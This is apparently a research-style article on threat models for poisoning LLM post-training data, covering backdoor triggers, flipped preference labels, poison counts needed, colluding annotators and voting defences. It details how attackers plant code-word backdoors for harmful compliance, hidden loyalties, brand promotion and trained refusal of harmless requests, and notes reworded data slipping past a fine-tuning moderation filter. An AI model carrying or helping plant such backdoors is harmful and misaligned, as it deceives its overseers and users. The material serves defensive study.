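# Threat models for poisoning post-training and alignment data

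## How post-training data is collected and what a threat model states

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training examples so that the finished machine learning model behaves as they want. This can happen in either of two stages of training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of words, mostly from the web, until it predicts text well. They then post-train it to be an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

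Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and the data comes from paid annotators, data vendors, people who publish datasets, other language models, and the assistant's users. A developer may never have met most of these suppliers. What a dishonest supplier could achieve depends on which training stage uses the data, which parts of each example the supplier writes, and how many of the supplier's examples end up in the training set.

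Few companies publish their post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models and every dataset used to train it. Researchers still use those datasets as a realistic pipeline. For example, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which examples a model has trained on, runs all three post-training stages on them. The table follows Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat.

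| Stage | What one record holds | Who writes it | Main checks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompt, answer | Users, dataset authors and models write prompts; mostly models write answers | Automatic filters for licence, completeness, repetition and topic | 2,152,112 |
| Preference training | Prompt, chosen answer, rejected answer | Models write both answers; a rule or a judge model picks the winner | Filters on content and on the length gap between answers | 259,922 |
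| Reinforcement learning | Prompt, often with an answer key, tests or constraints | Dataset authors and models write prompts and keys; the model in training writes answers | Checks on prompts and tests, some of them manual | 171,950 |

### Demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each record pairs a prompt x with an answer y for the model to imitate. Training lowers this loss:

L = −log π(y | x)

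Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. For a long answer, the loss is a sum with one term per token (a word or part of a word). The loss doesn't measure whether the answer is good, so training on a poisoned record makes each token of the attacker's answer more probable after that prompt and similar ones.

Ettinger and colleagues took 302,406 of the Instruct prompts, or 14 percent, from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Another 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Strangers therefore wrote part of this training set, though often only the prompt. For Olmo 3 Think, the sister model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the team used another model, DeepSeek R1, to write new answers to the WildChat prompts. For Instruct, the team replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5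 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. Replacing an answer would remove any poison it contained but would leave a poisoned prompt in the data.

Programs do most of the reviewing. They drop records with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other developers. They also run code against tests and sort chat prompts by topic. People are involved mainly at the end, when they try out the trained model in what the team calls "vibe tests". All of these checks are for quality control, so a fluent and complete answer with a slant planted in it would probably pass.

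### Preferences

A preference record holds a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such records to train a reward model r, which gives any answer a score. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the standard loss, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry, as

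L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The gap between the scores is the log odds that a judge picks y⁺.

Training on a preference record raises the reward model's score for the answer labeled better relative to its score for the other answer. A flipped label therefore moves the scores in the wrong direction. Each record's update is weighted by one minus the probability the model gives to its label, so a flipped label has the most effect where the model already ranks the answers correctly. If the model scores the better answer 3 points higher, a correctly labeled record has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. Correctly labeled records must then outnumber flipped ones to outweigh them.

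At this point the assistant itself has not changed. A second step, usually using the PPO algorithm, trains it to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The poisoned labels therefore affect the assistant indirectly. The reward model has to generalise from them, and the assistant then has to produce the favoured kind of answer on its own before any reward can reinforce it.

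Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the detour. It trains the assistant on the pairs directly:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to departures from it. The log ratios replace the reward scores. Training on one flipped record immediately raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one. On the first update, π and π₀ are identical, so the gap between the log ratios is zero and flipped and unflipped records have equal weight.

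Olmo 3 uses DPO, and no human rater chooses between the answers. For many pairs, the answer from Qwen3 32B is always preferred to the one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For others, GPT-4.1 judges answers from a pool of models, and the worst becomes the rejected answer. With no raters to corrupt, an attacker would need to compromise the files, the judge or the models that write the answers. In the Think preference data, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen answers for topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but they didn't filter the rejected answers because a bad one can still give a useful contrast. This leaves a gap, since the DPO loss trains on both chosen and rejected answers.

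### Verifiable rewards

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each record contains a prompt and a way to check the answer: a reference solution for mathematics, test cases for code, or a list of constraints that a program can verify. The model writes the answers itself.

Olmo 3 builds on an algorithm named GRPO. For each prompt the model produces a group of answers, a checker scores each one, and training raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average:

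A = reward of this answer − mean reward of the group

Suppose someone has replaced the answer key for a mathematics problem with a wrong one, and the group has eight answers, as in *WildTrace*. If none of the eight matches the wrong key, every reward is zero, every A is zero, and Olmo 3's training code discards the group. If one matches, its A is 7/8 and the other seven get −1/8. So a corrupted key, unlike poisoned demonstrations, can reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally.

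GRPO with rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so Sanderson and colleagues call it "essentially robust" to preference poisoning. However, its answer keys and tests can also come from outside. For the Think model, the Olmo team used the test cases of two published coding datasets directly. For other coding sources, language models wrote the tests, and the team kept problems whose sample solution passed more than 80 percent of them. About 29 percent of the Instruct prompts at this stage are general chat, where another language model, rather than a rule, scores the response between 0 and 1.

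### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. A dishonest annotator can poison the data, but only someone who trains or distributes a model can carry out model poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found researchers using "poisoning" alone for either attack, so readers can compare reported results only after checking which attack each experiment used.

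A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Early experiments used odd strings of letters as triggers. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also list long templates, themes, and cues in another language, and propose treating a trigger as a conditional pattern. They use a separate term, safety alignment drift, for changes that need no trigger, such as a model starting to refuse too little or too much in general.

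The kind of trigger affects what the attacker needs after training. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. This holds when the trigger is a code word, because somebody has to type it into the finished system. However, Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker alters no input after training. The trigger is a property that ordinary text can already have, such as being about political issues, so unsuspecting users set off the backdoor themselves.

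An attacker who can poison only a few records has reason to put a trigger in them, because of how a reward model's loss responds to flipped labels. Suppose the data contains many comparisons between the same good and bad answers, with a share f of the labels flipped. The loss is lowest when the good answer's score exceeds the bad answer's by log((1 − f)/f). With 5 percent flipped, the gap is about 2.9, so the good answer still scores well above the bad one; the ranking reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong. If every flipped record contains a trigger and no honest record does, a model that can detect the trigger can fit the two groups separately. All the labels in the triggered group are wrong, so the best fit reverses the ranking there and leaves it intact everywhere else. Real models do not separate the groups so cleanly, and only experiments can determine how many records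 the attack takes.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker precisely enough that the description can be tested. For post-training data, it has to cover who the attacker is, which fields they can write, what they know, how many records they can supply, what their goal is, and how much they need to avoid detection.

The actor's role determines much of the rest of the threat model. A contractor works through assigned tasks, which an employer may check. An anonymous chat user chooses the topic, can open a new account, and doesn't know whether anyone will train on the conversation.

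NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Li and colleagues more usefully classify the knowledge by its subject, which can be the task and its data, the training configuration, or the defences. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. This assumption is realistic for Olmo 3, whose training code and filter scripts are public, but it overstates what an outside annotator at a secretive company is likely to know.

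A threat model that gives the amount of poisoned data as a percentage should state what it is a percentage of. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on over 90 percent of triggered prompts, measured before preference training, by poisoning 2 percent of 4,500 refusal examples. That is 90 records, or 0.37 percent of the full SFT set of 24,500. Both percentages are correct, but confusing them causes an error of a factor of five. The choice of denominator also matters for Olmo 3 Instruct, where the three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million SFT prompts. An attacker who wants to weaken refusals has to counteract that 5 percent more than the large amount of mathematics and code.

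An attacker's goals can range from general damage to a narrow change in the model's behavior on one subject. They determine what counts as success and affect what must stay hidden. Fendley and colleagues distinguish input stealthiness, how well the poisoned data escapes detection, from model stealthiness, how well the poisoned model does. A related property is being clean-label, which means a human checker would agree with the label on each poisoned example. A contractor who wants to keep the job needs the data to look innocent for months. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work after release also needs the model to look innocent, which includes performing normally when the trigger is absent.

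### Which fields the actor can write

The writable fields are the easiest of these parts to overlook. Someone who writes whole records can pair any trigger with any answer and produce as many variations as the job allows. Annotators who write demonstrations can do this, and so can anyone whose dataset a developer copies unchanged.

A rater who controls only the label can do much less. The prompt and both answers are finished before the rater sees them, so the rater cannot insert a code word or add a sentence. The rater can only flip labels selectively, for example whenever a certain company or topic comes up, and this works only if that feature appears often enough in the queue. The rater is also limited by the answers available. If both refuse a dangerous request, choosing either one will not teach the model to comply.

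Experiments called "label flipping" often assume an adversary who can do more than flip labels. In the preference attack that Sanderson and colleagues tested, the adversary reverses the label and also adds a trigger phrase to the prompt. A rater who sees finished pairs cannot add that phrase, so the result applies to someone who can edit the dataset or a worker who both writes prompts and judges answers.

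A chat user who rates replies controls the prompt, which can contain any trigger, and the thumbs up or down, but the model writes the answer. The user can steer the answer through the prompt but can reward only what the model produces. If the developer keeps only the prompt, as the Olmo team did with WildChat conversations for its Think model, the rating and original answer don't affect training, and the user controls only the prompt.

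### The achievable count

The number of poisoned records that an actor can get into training is, to a first approximation,

k = n × p × s × q

where n is the number of items the actor supplies, p the share the actor poisons, s the share that the developer samples into the training set, and q the share of poisoned items that pass review. Take an imaginary contractor who judges 2,000 comparisons and poisons one in ten. The developer uses half of all comparisons, and review lets through 80 percent of the poisoned ones. Then k = 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80. In a preference dataset of 40,000 records that is a poison rate of 0.2 percent. Whether 80 is enough depends on the required count for the attack in question.

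The four factors affect one another. Suppose an auditor reads 100 of the contractor's items at random and recognises any poisoned one. If p is 10 percent, the chance that the auditor finds nothing is about 1 in 38,000. If p is 1 percent, it is 37 percent. After a single discovery, the developer can delete everything the contractor supplied, which reduces k to zero. A careful attacker would therefore supply more items and poison a smaller share of them.

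In real pipelines s varies widely. Olmo 3 Instruct used 18,761 prompts from a newer WildChat release for reinforcement learning. If that release holds the 4.8 million conversations its name suggests, sampling and filtering together kept about 1 in 250, and a user with 1,000 conversations in the pool could expect to place about four prompts. But s can also exceed one. The Think SFT set kept mathematics prompts from a public dataset that repeats each prompt 16 times with different answers, so one bad prompt there could become 16 records. The team also reused prompts across stages, drawing most of its preference prompts from the SFT pool. It trained Instruct on top of the Think SFT model, so that model's 2.27 million records (for the 7-billion-parameter version) are an upstream source for both models.

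Sometimes a rule with no security purpose caps k. WildChat contains a lot of role-play, and in one intermediate set of 57,819 samples, Ettinger and colleagues found a single fictional character 1,284 times. They limited each character to ten mentions. An attacker who had used such a name as a trigger would have kept at most ten records, however many conversations they had supplied.

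## What attackers aim for and how many poisoned examples that takes

The number of poisoned records an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. In experiments, fewer than a hundred poisoned demonstrations have often been enough to teach a model one exception to its usual behaviour, such as answering harmful requests after a code word. Broader changes that affect every user, such as working a brand name into everyday answers, have sometimes taken thousands of records.

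| What the model does | Who might want it | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | Someone who plans to use the finished model for crime, or to sell access to it | A secret phrase, so that safety tests still show refusals |
| Promotes or disparages a product, person or view | Marketers, political campaigns, governments | Ordinary questions, because the attacker wants an audience |
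| Refuses too much | A competitor, or an opponent of some use of the model | Ordinary questions, perhaps on one topic |
| Asserts falsehoods | Propagandists, fraudsters | Questions on one topic |
| Writes insecure code | Intruders who will attack the software later | A date, or signs of a particular customer's project |
| Loses quality or produces gibberish | A competitor, an extortionist | A secret phrase, because no developer would release a model that fails everywhere |
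| Serves a hidden principal | An insider or a state that wants lasting influence | Situations that affect the principal's interests |

Hidden loyalties of the last kind mostly concern people inside a laboratory, who can do more than edit data.

### How experiments measure success

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measure a backdoor with three scores. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a phrase resembling the trigger. In one run, after training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Clean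 accuracy was 100 percent and near-trigger accuracy was 93 percent, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would usually have seen a refusal.

Promotion needs a different measure of success, because an unpoisoned model also mentions brands. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the rate at which an unpoisoned model mentions the target from the poisoned model's rate. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts the raw share of outputs that contain the planted content. One of its planted words is "birds" and the task is writing poems, so some of the measured success may come from poems that would have mentioned birds anyway. *PoisonForge* also reports a spillover rate, which is how often the planted content appears in tasks the attacker did not target.

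### A near-constant count for triggered behaviour

Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, attacking larger models would require more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount.

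The attack's effect was measured as a rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The result was the same even though this percentage varied about twentyfold.

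In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data poisoned to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

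For post-training, the fine-tuning experiments matter more. Here each poisoned record paired a harmful question and a trigger with a compliant answer, and the whole SFT set ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned records. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team fitted this curve:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent on n by 14 percent, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3 percent) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03 percent). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same runs, so the curve summarizes the range tested and is a poor guide outside it.

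A repeat of the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor passed 80 percent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Harmful compliance also took more examples on this model than on Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

A single supplier could insert this many poisoned examples. The hypothetical contractor in the previous section got 80 poisoned records into training, which would probably be enough if they were demonstrations of this kind.

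### Conditions behind the small counts

The data that grew a hundredfold in the Llama experiment was harmless chat. Souly and colleagues always matched the number of refusals of harmful questions to the number of poisoned examples, so a dataset with 30 poisoned examples had 30 refusals, whatever its size. In a real safety set, such as the roughly 110,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct, refusals would far outnumber poisoned examples. There is some evidence that a backdoor can survive this imbalance, since the 90 poisoned examples used by Sanderson and colleagues worked among 4,500 refusals. Neither experiment shows how the number of poisoned examples needed changes as refusals grow into the tens of thousands.

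Training settings affect the number of poisoned examples needed more than dataset size does. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80 percent success rose from 20 to 90. The position of the poisoned examples also matters. With all of them at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Poisoned examples at the end had little effect when the learning rate declined during training, as it commonly does.

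A count of poisoned examples is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times the model sees each one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a small classifier that screens prompts for malicious instructions, so that a trigger would make it pass them as harmless. Ten poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones had almost no effect. With 15, the classifier passed 31 percent of malicious prompts with the trigger, with 20 it passed 73 percent, and with 25 it passed all of them. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, so the classifier saw each example between five and six times. In the 25-example run, it therefore saw poisoned examples about 140 times in total, whereas Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for a single pass. An attacker's minimum may not be 25 if the developer trains for only one epoch.

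Later training can undo the backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had the language-switching backdoor, using German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply cut the backdoor's success rate, which was below 30 percent by 100 examples. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model. These examples addressed the planted behaviour directly, which is easier when the defender knows what it is. Still, the low counts of poisoned examples apply to a model immediately after poisoning, and a developer may train it further before release.

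The planted behaviours were also simple. A model can already produce gibberish, change language and answer a question instead of refusing it, so the backdoor only has to trigger these behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

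Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a harder behaviour in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They trained models to write safe web code when the prompt gave one year and code with a security hole when it gave the following year. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned, and the models went through it five times. Most of the GPT models tested did not learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 examples were poisoned. Every clean example was a similar coding task with only the year changed, so the models also had to notice a small difference.

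### Preference data and the poison rate

Poisoned comparisons appear to be less efficient than poisoned demonstrations. In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of triggered attack on 21 open models trained with DPO. For content injection, they edited the preferred answers in about 4,800 pairs to mention a company or a political subject. This was 3 percent of the roughly 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For what they call alignment deterioration, they swapped the better and worse answers in 3,098 pairs, or 5 percent, of another dataset, UltraFeedback.

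Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B but by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Judging by scores from the deterioration attack, it is easier to make a model unhelpful than to make it assert falsehoods. The attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 percent, depending on the model, but truthfulness by at most 20 percent and honesty by at most 12 percent.

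Fu and colleagues then varied the poison rate r from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency f rises in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of the carmaker Tesla, the line is

log f = 143r − 7.4

with r as a fraction. Read with natural logarithms, it gives a frequency of about 0.25 percent at a 1 percent poison rate, 4.5 percent at 3 percent, and 79 percent at 5 percent. The authors conclude that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially, but the line implies the opposite at low rates. At the imaginary contractor's poison rate of 0.2 percent, mentions would go from about 6 in 10,000 answers to 8.

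This is compatible with the near-constant count because Fu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so the number and percentage of poisoned pairs rose together, and either could be the cause. Their main trigger, an everyday question that fits naturally at the end of many prompts, was also weak. At the same 3 percent poison rate, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6 percent of the time with that trigger and 97 percent of the time with an out-of-place word. An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that looks innocent in the data and one that needs fewer records. Rewordings of the everyday question also set off the deterioration attack weakly, so testers have some chance of finding it by accident.

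### Why behaviour without a trigger may need more

Suppose 1 percent of the answers in a large SFT set mention a brand, and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones. The training loss is lowest when the model mentions the brand in 1 percent of its answers. To raise that to 50 percent, the attacker would have to write half the dataset, and if the developer doubled the clean data, the attacker would have to double the poison. If the poisoned prompts contain a trigger, the model can fit those records separately, however much other data there is.

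Experiments on promotion without a trigger have accordingly used more poisoned examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoPoison, a method that asks a language model to answer ordinary instructions while mentioning a fast-food brand. It then stores each answer with the original instruction, so the record doesn't show the request to mention the brand. Shu and colleagues poisoned 1 to 10 percent of a 52,000-example SFT set, or 520 to 5,200 records, and tested the trained models on 15,011 instructions from another source. The models mentioned the brand more often as the poison rate rose. The method also worked with a web link, which the models reproduced exactly, and worked best with an invented brand. Shu and colleagues compare the attack to search engine optimisation, in which firms compete to appear in search results.

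The same method can train a model to refuse harmless instructions. The language model that writes the poison generates a plausible reason for declining each one. Models trained on these records refused new questions, such as how aeroplanes fly, and gave new reasons suited to each. When Shu and colleagues used one stock refusal instead, the models gave fewer reasoned refusals as the poison rate rose. Varied refusals therefore help the behaviour carry over to new questions, and they are also harder to find by searching for repeated text.

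PoisonForge looks like a counterexample because it needed only ten poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues added them to 1,000 clean ones and trained 12 models for six epochs. The poison was meant to make the models insert a certain word or kind of word whenever they wrote a poem from a title, without a special trigger phrase. The average success rate was 38.8 percent, and 11 of the 12 models passed 70 percent with their most effective version of the poison. Spillover to other tasks averaged 0.47 percent.

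The clean examples, however, came from 20 other tasks and included no poems of this kind. The task itself acted as a trigger, and the ten poisoned records were its only examples. If a developer's dataset already held thousands of clean poems, training would pull the model towards those instead. The attack is therefore better suited to subjects that the developer's data barely covers.

In PoisonForge, success depended heavily on how the poisoned answers were written. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each poisoned answer gave 57.7 percent success, against 26.0 percent for one mention. With one mention, success fell from 33.7 percent for answers of 100 words to 11.4 percent for answers of 1,000. The models could also learn a category, such as years. After training on ten answers containing seven different years, they used an average of 39 different years.

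The low count may also depend on how the developer trains. Most of the PoisonForge runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of updating the model's existing ones. Average attack success fell from 43.1 to 4.7 percent in runs that updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues attribute this to full fine-tuning spreading the poison's signal more thinly. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues had found that a lower rate alone raises the number of poisoned examples needed. Until someone repeats the comparison at several learning rates, it is only weak evidence that updating every weight protects a model.

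Reinforcement learning can turn a rare behaviour into a constant one. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker, such as a marketing team, who wants a model to praise or criticise a named company or group. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a preference dataset of 349,000 (1 percent) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6 percent). Some pairs ranked an answer with the wanted mention above an ordinary answer. In others, the lower-ranked answer mentioned the target with the wrong sentiment. The developer in this experiment also used the preferred answers for SFT, and poisoned examples made up 5.1 and 2.3 percent of the two SFT sets.

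The experiment used best-of-N training, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on the picked answers. The experiment repeated this three times. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10 percent of answers. By that measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. When the goal was praise, ten of the 12 attacks reached at least 95 percent. Criticism was harder, and five of the criticism attacks stayed at or below 3 percent.

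Attacks always succeeded when the model already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3 percent of the time after SFT. If each of 32 answers has a 5.3 percent chance of containing the mention, at least one will contain it about 82 percent of the time. A poisoned reward model that reliably picks that answer will make the mention common after one round. The attack needs both poisoned SFT data and a poisoned reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, it selected few with the mention until most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend getting SFT and reward-model data from different sources.

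The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, at about 72 percent, so a standard accuracy test would not detect the poisoning. It would be easier to notice in the finished assistant, which in the strongest attacks mentioned the company in nearly every answer, even when it was irrelevant.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Besides the insecure code described above, they tested poison that taught models to comply with harmful requests or to be hostile towards a politician, both without a trigger. Larger models learned these two behaviours more readily. If the regression uses natural logarithms, the harmfulness score of a model ten times larger rose by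 about 0.15 more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models also tended to learn insecure code more readily, but this trend was not statistically significant. In one family, Gemma-2, larger models were more resistant.

These small amounts of poisoned data worked without a trigger because the clean data did not counteract them. In the test of harmful compliance, the clean data consisted of book passages and contained no refusals. The team used the same kind of clean data when fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the plain harmful examples but accepted a version reworded to resemble a known jailbreak. When these reworded examples made up 2 percent of the data, GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful prompts with the same rewording fell from 94 to 4 percent.

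Later evidence on model size is mixed. Lelle's classifier needed fewer poisoned examples when built on a model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 1.5 billion. Five examples gave 58 percent success on the larger model and none on the smaller. Fu and colleagues found that larger Qwen-2.5 models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones, but that larger Yi-1.5 models were generally less vulnerable. Sun and colleagues report no significant relationship between model size and attack success.

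That last result pools several families, though, and the figures within each family look much more like those of Bowen and colleagues. In PoisonForge, average success for Qwen-2 was 30 percent at 3 billion parameters, 37 at 7 billion, 52 at 14 billion and 48 at 32 billion. It also rose with size for Qwen-3 and slightly for Llama, and fell slightly for Gemma-2. Each comparison covers only two to four models on a single task, so this is weak evidence. None of the experiments suggests that a developer can count on size for protection. The open models tested had at most 72 billion parameters.

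## Paid annotators

A paid annotator's influence over a model depends mostly on the task. The attacks that need the fewest records use complete demonstrations, so annotators who write answers have much more influence per record than those who only compare them.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, relied on the same people for both jobs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, so an average contractor would have written about 325 demonstrations. A contractor who poisoned a fifth of them would have added 65 poisoned records to the training data. Backdoors mostly needed between 20 and 90 in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. InstructGPT was also trained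 on its demonstrations 16 times over, which would probably have strengthened the effect, though the reinforcement learning that followed could have weakened it.

For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, or about 825 rankings per person. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can reverse 36 comparisons. However, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine answers had no more weight than a ranking of four.

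Anthropic's workers had a mixture of the two kinds of access. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected the data it later published as HH-RLHF. A worker wrote a message to a model, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. The worker controlled the prompt and the label, while the model wrote the answers. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80 percent of the data, an average of about 4 percent each.

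In the red-teaming part of this collection, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and had to pick the more harmful of two. Training later treated the other reply as better. A worker who wanted to reward harmful replies would therefore have picked the less harmful one, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for a misread instruction.

Some later workforces are much larger. xAI had roughly 1,500 data annotators before it laid off about 500 of them, Business Insider reported in September 2025. If 1,500 annotators split the work equally, each would set 0.07 percent of the labels, or about 67 in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Some annotators now write grading rubrics, which affect every answer that a model scores with them.

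### Majority votes, accomplices and extra accounts

To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most InstructGPT comparisons. With 40 equal annotators and one label per comparison, each person sets 2.5 percent of the labels. Suppose the developer instead collects three labels per comparison from randomly chosen annotators and keeps the majority. Each annotator now sees 3/40, or 7.5 percent, of the comparisons, but a dishonest vote matters only where the other two annotators disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of those comparisons, the dishonest annotator decides

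0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 1.9 percent

of the dataset. That is a small improvement for three times the labelling cost. The assumption of a quarter is realistic, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If honest annotators disagreed on more than a third of comparisons, one dishonest annotator would decide more of the dataset under majority voting than under single labels.

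When several annotators vote on each comparison, the vote mainly limits which comparisons an attacker can decide. If one reply gives dangerous help and the other refuses, honest annotators will usually agree and outvote a lone attacker. They are more likely to split over replies of similar quality, and then the attacker's vote can decide the result. Deciding these close comparisons won't teach a model to help with crimes, but it could be enough to make the model favour a brand or a political view.

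Accomplices can outvote an honest annotator whenever two of them get the same comparison. The table is again based on 40 equal accounts, random assignment and a one-in-four rate of honest disagreement.

| Dishonest accounts | Share with one label each | Share where they hold the majority | Share where they break a tie | Total decided with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
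| 2 | 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 19.7% |

Going from two colluding accounts to four raises the share of items where they hold the majority almost sixfold. With eight accounts, majority voting gives almost no protection. These figures are the same whether eight people conspire or one person runs all eight accounts, but a person working alone doesn't have to recruit anyone or risk being exposed by a conspirator.

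### Backdoors from workers who write prompts

In the best-known experiment on dishonest annotators, the annotators have the same access that Anthropic's workers had. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagine a worker who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret code word, and marks the more harmful reply as better. The worker wants the model to refuse harmful requests from everyone except people who know the word.

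To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took the roughly 42,500 red-teaming comparisons in HH-RLHF, added the code word to a random subset of the prompts and swapped the labels on those records. They then trained reward models built on Llama 2 and measured how often each model scored the safer reply higher. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Poison rate | Approximate records | Accuracy without the code word | Accuracy with the code word |
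|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
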